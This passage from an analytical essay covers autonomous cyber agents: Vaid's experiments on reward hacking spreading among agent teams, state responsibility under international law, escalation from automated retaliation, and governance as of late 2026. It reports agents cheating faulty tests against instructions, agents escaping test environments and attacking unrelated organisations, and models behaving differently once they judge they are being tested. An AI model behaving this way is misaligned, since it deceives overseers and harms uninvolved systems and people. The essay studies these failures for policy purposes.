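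The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The newer models in the British study more often said they were being tested. In Anthropic's re-creation, they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Neither result shows how they would behave on a network they took to be real. A rate of 30 percent would still be alarming for an agent with access to a company's servers.

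### Cheating that spreads

All four of Anthropic's incidents involved a model working alone, so they are not a test of Tyugu's fears about groups. A closer test is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), for which Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. They could accept the failure, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

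Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Ninety-four percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but did not prevent it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

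Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

This is only loosely an unwanted coalition, because the agents had no agreement or common plan. Cheating spread mostly through agents copying what seemed to work. Anyone could have read the full record of the exchange, so the problem was not that people could see only part of it. The experiments better support Tyugu's claim that checking each member of a group can't guarantee how the group will behave. A company that tested one of these agents alone would have seen a 7 percent cheating rate, with no sign of the 94 percent rate in the group.

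The results may not apply to every team of agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

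This could still happen in cyber defence. Suppose one of Company A's agents clears an alarm by switching off the detector that raised it, and the shared log records the alarm as resolved. Other agents might then do the same. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent worked much better if the cheat had not yet been accepted, with 20 percent of agents copying an unlabelled cheat after a warning, compared with 82 percent for an accepted one. Company A would therefore do well to have someone check that the threat has gone before the alarm is marked as resolved.

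## Who answers for an agent's actions, and could automated defence widen a conflict?

When an agent attacks a system that nobody told it to attack, someone may have to answer for the damage. Heinl takes this problem from Guarino in her paper in the NATO CCD COE proceedings.

In NATO CCD COE's 2013 volume, Guarino wrote that an agent is legally no different from any other tool or weapon. If a state uses one to do the kind of damage that bombs do, the UN Charter's ban on the use of force applies. But he was unsure whether the state would always be responsible for what the agent did. If a navy sent an agent to spy on a foreign shipyard and the agent decided to shut down the port next door, the navy might not have known which methods the agent would use or which systems it would enter. Guarino thought it would be difficult to hold an agent's creators responsible for everything it did, which would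 give military leaders "the broadest possible extent of plausible deniability".

He also suggested that the law might treat the agent itself as a "state agent", much as it treats a soldier or an official. Heinl leaves this out and reports only that the state's responsibility is unclear and that international law may need revision.

### A watermark in the code

Guarino's remedy was a signature or watermark in the agent's code that identifies where it came from, like the national markings on military drones. He wanted any treaty on cyber warfare to require such marks, so that people could tell a military agent from a civilian one. He also thought the marks would make the planners of an operation act more responsibly.

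Heinl calls watermarks an important recommendation but doubts that anyone could enforce them, because malicious states and other attackers would not comply. The objection is strong, since an attacker who wants to stay anonymous has no reason to sign the malware, and a mark would help defenders detect it. A simple mark could even make attribution worse, since one country could copy another's mark into its own agent. A cryptographic signature would be much harder to forge, but an unsigned agent could still have come from anyone.

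Marks are more useful where someone can turn unmarked agents away. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. Only about 17,000 people were behind these accounts, so it was hard to know who was running any one agent. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention proposals to give agents cryptographic identities and to keep logs of their actions for auditors. A bank could then refuse to deal with an agent that had no identity. But Heinl's objection still holds for attacks, because an agent that breaks into the bank bypasses this check.

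### An agent that exceeds its task

The most direct reply to Guarino is a chapter by the legal scholar Samuli Haataja in NATO CCDCOE's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). Haataja starts from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Lawyers widely accept much of their content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty. Under them, a state is responsible for what its armed forces, intelligence agencies and other organs do, even when officials disobey orders, as long as they are acting in an official capacity.

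A state can be held responsible for its soldiers' actions even when they may have been acting against orders, as a 1929 ruling against Mexico shows. Members of Mexico's armed forces tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, who ran a boarding house in Mexico City. When they failed, they took him to their barracks and later killed him. The tribunal held Mexico responsible because the men had used their uniforms and barracks.

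Haataja applies the same rule to software. A state is responsible for an agent's actions if an official used it in an official capacity, even if the agent then did something unexpected. The navy's government would therefore be responsible for the agent's effects on the port as well as the shipyard.

Haataja also wrote the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, which concludes that autonomy makes breaches more likely but that the core legal issues are not new. His main example is Stuxnet, which spread to computers outside Iran but left them undamaged because its makers had built it for one specific set of equipment. An AI agent that worked out its own route would be harder to predict. If it wrecked machinery in a third country, the state that launched it would have used force against that country, whether or not it meant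 to. Intention does matter under a separate rule that forbids states to coerce one another in their own affairs.

So the doubt that Heinl took from Guarino was too strong, at least for agents that a state's own officials launch. The British test of July 2026 comes close to a real example of this, because a government institute's agents attacked outside targets on their own initiative. By Haataja's reasoning, Britain could not have escaped responsibility by blaming the models, though the attacks probably broke no rule of international law because they did so little known harm.

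Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that states are responsible for the agents they deploy, but they expect evidence of that responsibility to be harder to gather when an agent picks its own targets and methods.

The law is also less clear about private defenders. A state is responsible for a company's actions if it has given the company governmental powers, directs or controls those actions, or later adopts them as its own. An electricity company that protects its own network may meet none of these conditions. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that responsibility for such a company's agent could be spread among the agent's designers, vendors, operators and owners, none of whom made the decision at the time. The new American programme for vetted companies is a clearer case because two federal officials approve each operation, so the US government would find it hard to deny responsibility.

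Individuals are harder to hold responsible than states, since criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge. In the same volume as Guarino's paper, Jody Prescott argued that responsibility lies with the last person to authorise the activity, and a log can record who that was. But Prescott conceded that this is fair only if the commander can expect the system to behave predictably, which becomes harder to assume as systems grow more complex and run for longer on their own.

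Part 2 of Heinl's 2015 report still treats the question of who answers for an agent's actions as open. It cites Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, who observed that nobody can hold a robot responsible and wondered whether the commander or the state should answer instead. Both can, because a state can owe compensation for an act while a court tries the officer who ordered it.

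### Automated retaliation

Heinl does not develop a theory of escalation or explain how one automated response might provoke another, or what would make either side stop. She comes closest with a warning that defences able to retaliate automatically carry "too high a risk" of misfiring or hitting an innocent party. She attributes this to "computer experts", but her footnote names only one, the security researcher Dmitri Alperovitch, who had written about deterrence for the 2011 conference.

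A hypothetical case shows how such a mistake could widen a conflict. Hackers working for one state break into a hospital's server in a neutral country and use it to control malware inside a second state's electricity grid, where that state's government runs a defensive agent. The agent traces the malware's traffic to the server within seconds, but it has no information about who controls the server or what else runs on it.

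The agent could lawfully block the server's traffic at the edge of its own network, which would cut the malware off until the hackers switched to another server. It could also enter the hospital's server to look for clues. According to the Australian study, few states would currently call this a breach of sovereignty, although France and Iran have suggested that any unauthorised entry is one.

Or the agent could shut the server down. If the hospital keeps its patient records there, doctors lose access to them and may have to cancel operations. The defending state has probably violated the neutral country's sovereignty, and if patients die, it may have used force against that country. The hackers move to another server, and the state that started the conflict loses nothing. The neutral country can see only an attack on a hospital that came from the defending state. If it also has an agent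 that retaliates automatically, two countries that had no quarrel are now attacking each other.

A person might have prevented this by phoning the hospital, but that could take hours, and the grid might fail in the meantime. Prescott's compromise was to let software act alone when the effects would stay inside computers, and to leave the decision to a commander when people or physical objects might be harmed. This rule would protect the hospital only if the agent had identified the server as a hospital's.

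### Could small retaliations spiral?

Heinl's paper lacks an argument about escalation, but Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School makes one in the preceding chapter of NATO CCD COE's 2014 volume. Hathaway begins with a gap in the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 lets a state use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack", which most lawyers take to mean a more serious use of force. Nearly all cyber attacks between states are too minor to count as armed attacks.

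Some lawyers wanted to let the victims respond with countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Hathaway replies that the rules on countermeasures exclude force. A victim that uses force when it hacks back therefore also breaks the law.

She thinks the gap is useful because it makes states put up with small attacks. If they could answer every minor use of force with force, she expects retaliation would probably get out of control. It would also be hard to confine the new rule to cyberattacks, so a shot fired across a border might justify a forceful reply too.

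Hathaway admits that this position can look absurd, since it seems to favour attackers who stay just below the threshold for self-defence. Harold Koh, as legal adviser to the US State Department, had taken the opposite view, that any illegal use of force could justify self-defence. Hathaway answers that victims have other options, including sanctions, asset freezes, travel bans and blocking the attacker's addresses.

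Hathaway's practical argument has lasted better than her legal one, which assumes that hacking back is a use of force. According to the Australian study, most states judge this by an operation's scale and effects, and briefly disabling a server might not qualify. More states now also accept that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without being a use of force, which may give victims grounds for milder countermeasures. But even a mild countermeasure could hit the hospital and provoke a reply. Hathaway also warns of harm to people whose computers an attacker is using.

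Heinl was writing about government decisions. Automatic retaliation would remove the pause in which an official can decide not to respond to a small attack.

### Has machine speed made escalation more likely?

There is no publicly known case in which two states' automated defences have drawn them into a wider conflict, so the evidence is indirect.

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system must act faster than people can approve its actions. In their hypothetical example, a power grid's agent may have to isolate a hijacked substation within milliseconds, while official procedures take minutes or longer. The agent also blocks and reroutes traffic, which could disrupt a neighbouring country's network before anyone there knows what is happening. The test incidents of 2026 showed that agents can attack real organisations unrelated to their task.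 Agents that fight one another can also behave in ways their makers do not expect. Mayhem, which won DARPA's 2016 contest, often surprised its developers with its decisions about which of its own flaws to repair.

Other evidence suggests that people still limit what agents can do. Yazdinejad and colleagues find that most defences in critical infrastructure operate under fixed rules and human oversight, and that grid operators would not normally let software alter safety equipment without a person's approval. None of the 2026 test incidents is known to have provoked a counter-attack, but this is only mildly reassuring because private victims generally have no legal right to strike back.

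The risk would rise sharply if governments let agents retaliate abroad without approval. The Australian Army Research Centre study lists what such an agent would have to decide before it could lawfully use force in self-defence: which state was behind the attack, whether the damage amounted to an armed attack, whether blocking the traffic or negotiating would be enough, and how much force was proportionate. Some of these are political decisions that nobody can program in advance. The study therefore describes automatic hack-backs as riskier than planned offensive operations, whose effects a government can usually foresee.

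### Why Heinl doubted bans and treaties

Governments held their first UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, a few weeks before Heinl's conference. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 45 organisations in 22 countries, wanted a treaty to ban weapons that attack without human intervention. Heinl thought an outright ban could be "close to impossible to enforce", because regulation tends to lag behind technology, hostile groups would ignore it, and somebody will probably build any tool that can be built.

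Part 2 of the 2015 report adds that a moratorium would probably not stop development, because countries had already invested heavily and the technology also had uses in medicine and industry. Heinl also reports a moral argument against a ban, which is that machines do not seek revenge and might harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. But she warns that it might be too late to impose effective limits once the technology has matured.

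These doubts are reasonable, but a treaty could still be useful, just as laws against hacking are useful even though criminals ignore them. It could stop law-abiding armed forces from adopting automatic retaliation even if others kept it, though the law-abiding forces would worry about being at a disadvantage.

Heinl also assumed that software would be hard to control at its source. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that by early July 2026 a US export-control order had made Anthropic suspend two of its most capable models for all foreign nationals, which in effect disabled them for every customer. A government can evidently cut off a leading commercial model quickly, but it can't do the same to an open model that people have already downloaded.

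Csernatoni and Pawlak want the European Union to press for red lines against autonomous attacks on hospitals, other critical civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems. This avoids part of Heinl's objection, because it limits what states do with agents without having to stop anyone from writing the software. It would still be hard to prove who had crossed a line.

### Guidelines, scenarios and regular reviews

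To help governments prepare, Heinl herself proposed guidelines that would give policymakers an independent, high-level analysis of the gaps in policy. She wanted planners to work through every scenario, including far-fetched ones, and to base policy on a deep technical understanding of the systems. She also wanted the public to join the debate early, before misunderstandings and science-fiction fears settled in.

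The 2015 report adds regular stocktaking as an alternative to a ban or to waiting too long. Heinl took the idea from Britain's 2010 defence review, which favoured making only the decisions needed for a short period, such as four years, and postponing the rest until more was known. The principle is sensible, but four years is now far too long. In 2026, only about eight months passed between the first model completing the AI Security Institute's small test network and models breaking into its hardest one.

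Heinl does not say who should write the guidelines, how often reviews should happen, or what finding should lead a government to act. The four principles that Yazdinejad and colleagues proposed in a July 2026 paper for the Balsillie Papers series are more specific because they describe how a defensive system should work. In the hospital case, they might mean the following.

| Principle | Possible rule for the grid's agent |
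|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | It may block traffic on its own network but may not enter or disable a foreign server. |
| Escalation thresholds | It must get a person's approval before any step that could affect systems abroad. |
| Auditability | It records what it detected and why it acted, so that investigators can check later. |
| Cross-border coordination | Its operators have a contact in the neutral country who can find out what the server does. |

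An engineer could build most of this and an inspector could test it. Heinl's policy suggestions are not specific enough to build from, although the technical safeguards she cites from Tyugu and Guarino come closer. But she was writing when hardly anyone had an agent to regulate, and a call for scenario planning was more useful then than it would be now.

### Where the rules stood in December 2026

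The UN talks that began in 2014 have continued under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, since 2017 in a formal group of government experts. The group's latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement, by consensus, in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even a successful conference would probably do little about software agents. In their introduction to the 2021 NATO CCDCOE book, Ann Väljataga and Rain Liivoja noted that the experts had "studiously avoided" the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. Separate UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace have largely ignored autonomy.

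The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons excludes cyber operations. The department kept this exclusion from the 2012 version when it revised the directive in January 2023. An American military agent that attacks computers therefore does not need the special review that the directive requires for some armed robots, though international law still applies to it.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap, because it does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but it applies to companies that make general-purpose models. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations'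 systems.

An investigation would examine the companies' duties under European law, and would not decide when a state is responsible for an agent's actions. It may also be limited by the Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers say covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the Act does not apply to a commercial agent that escapes from a test or to a military agent that attacks the wrong hospital.
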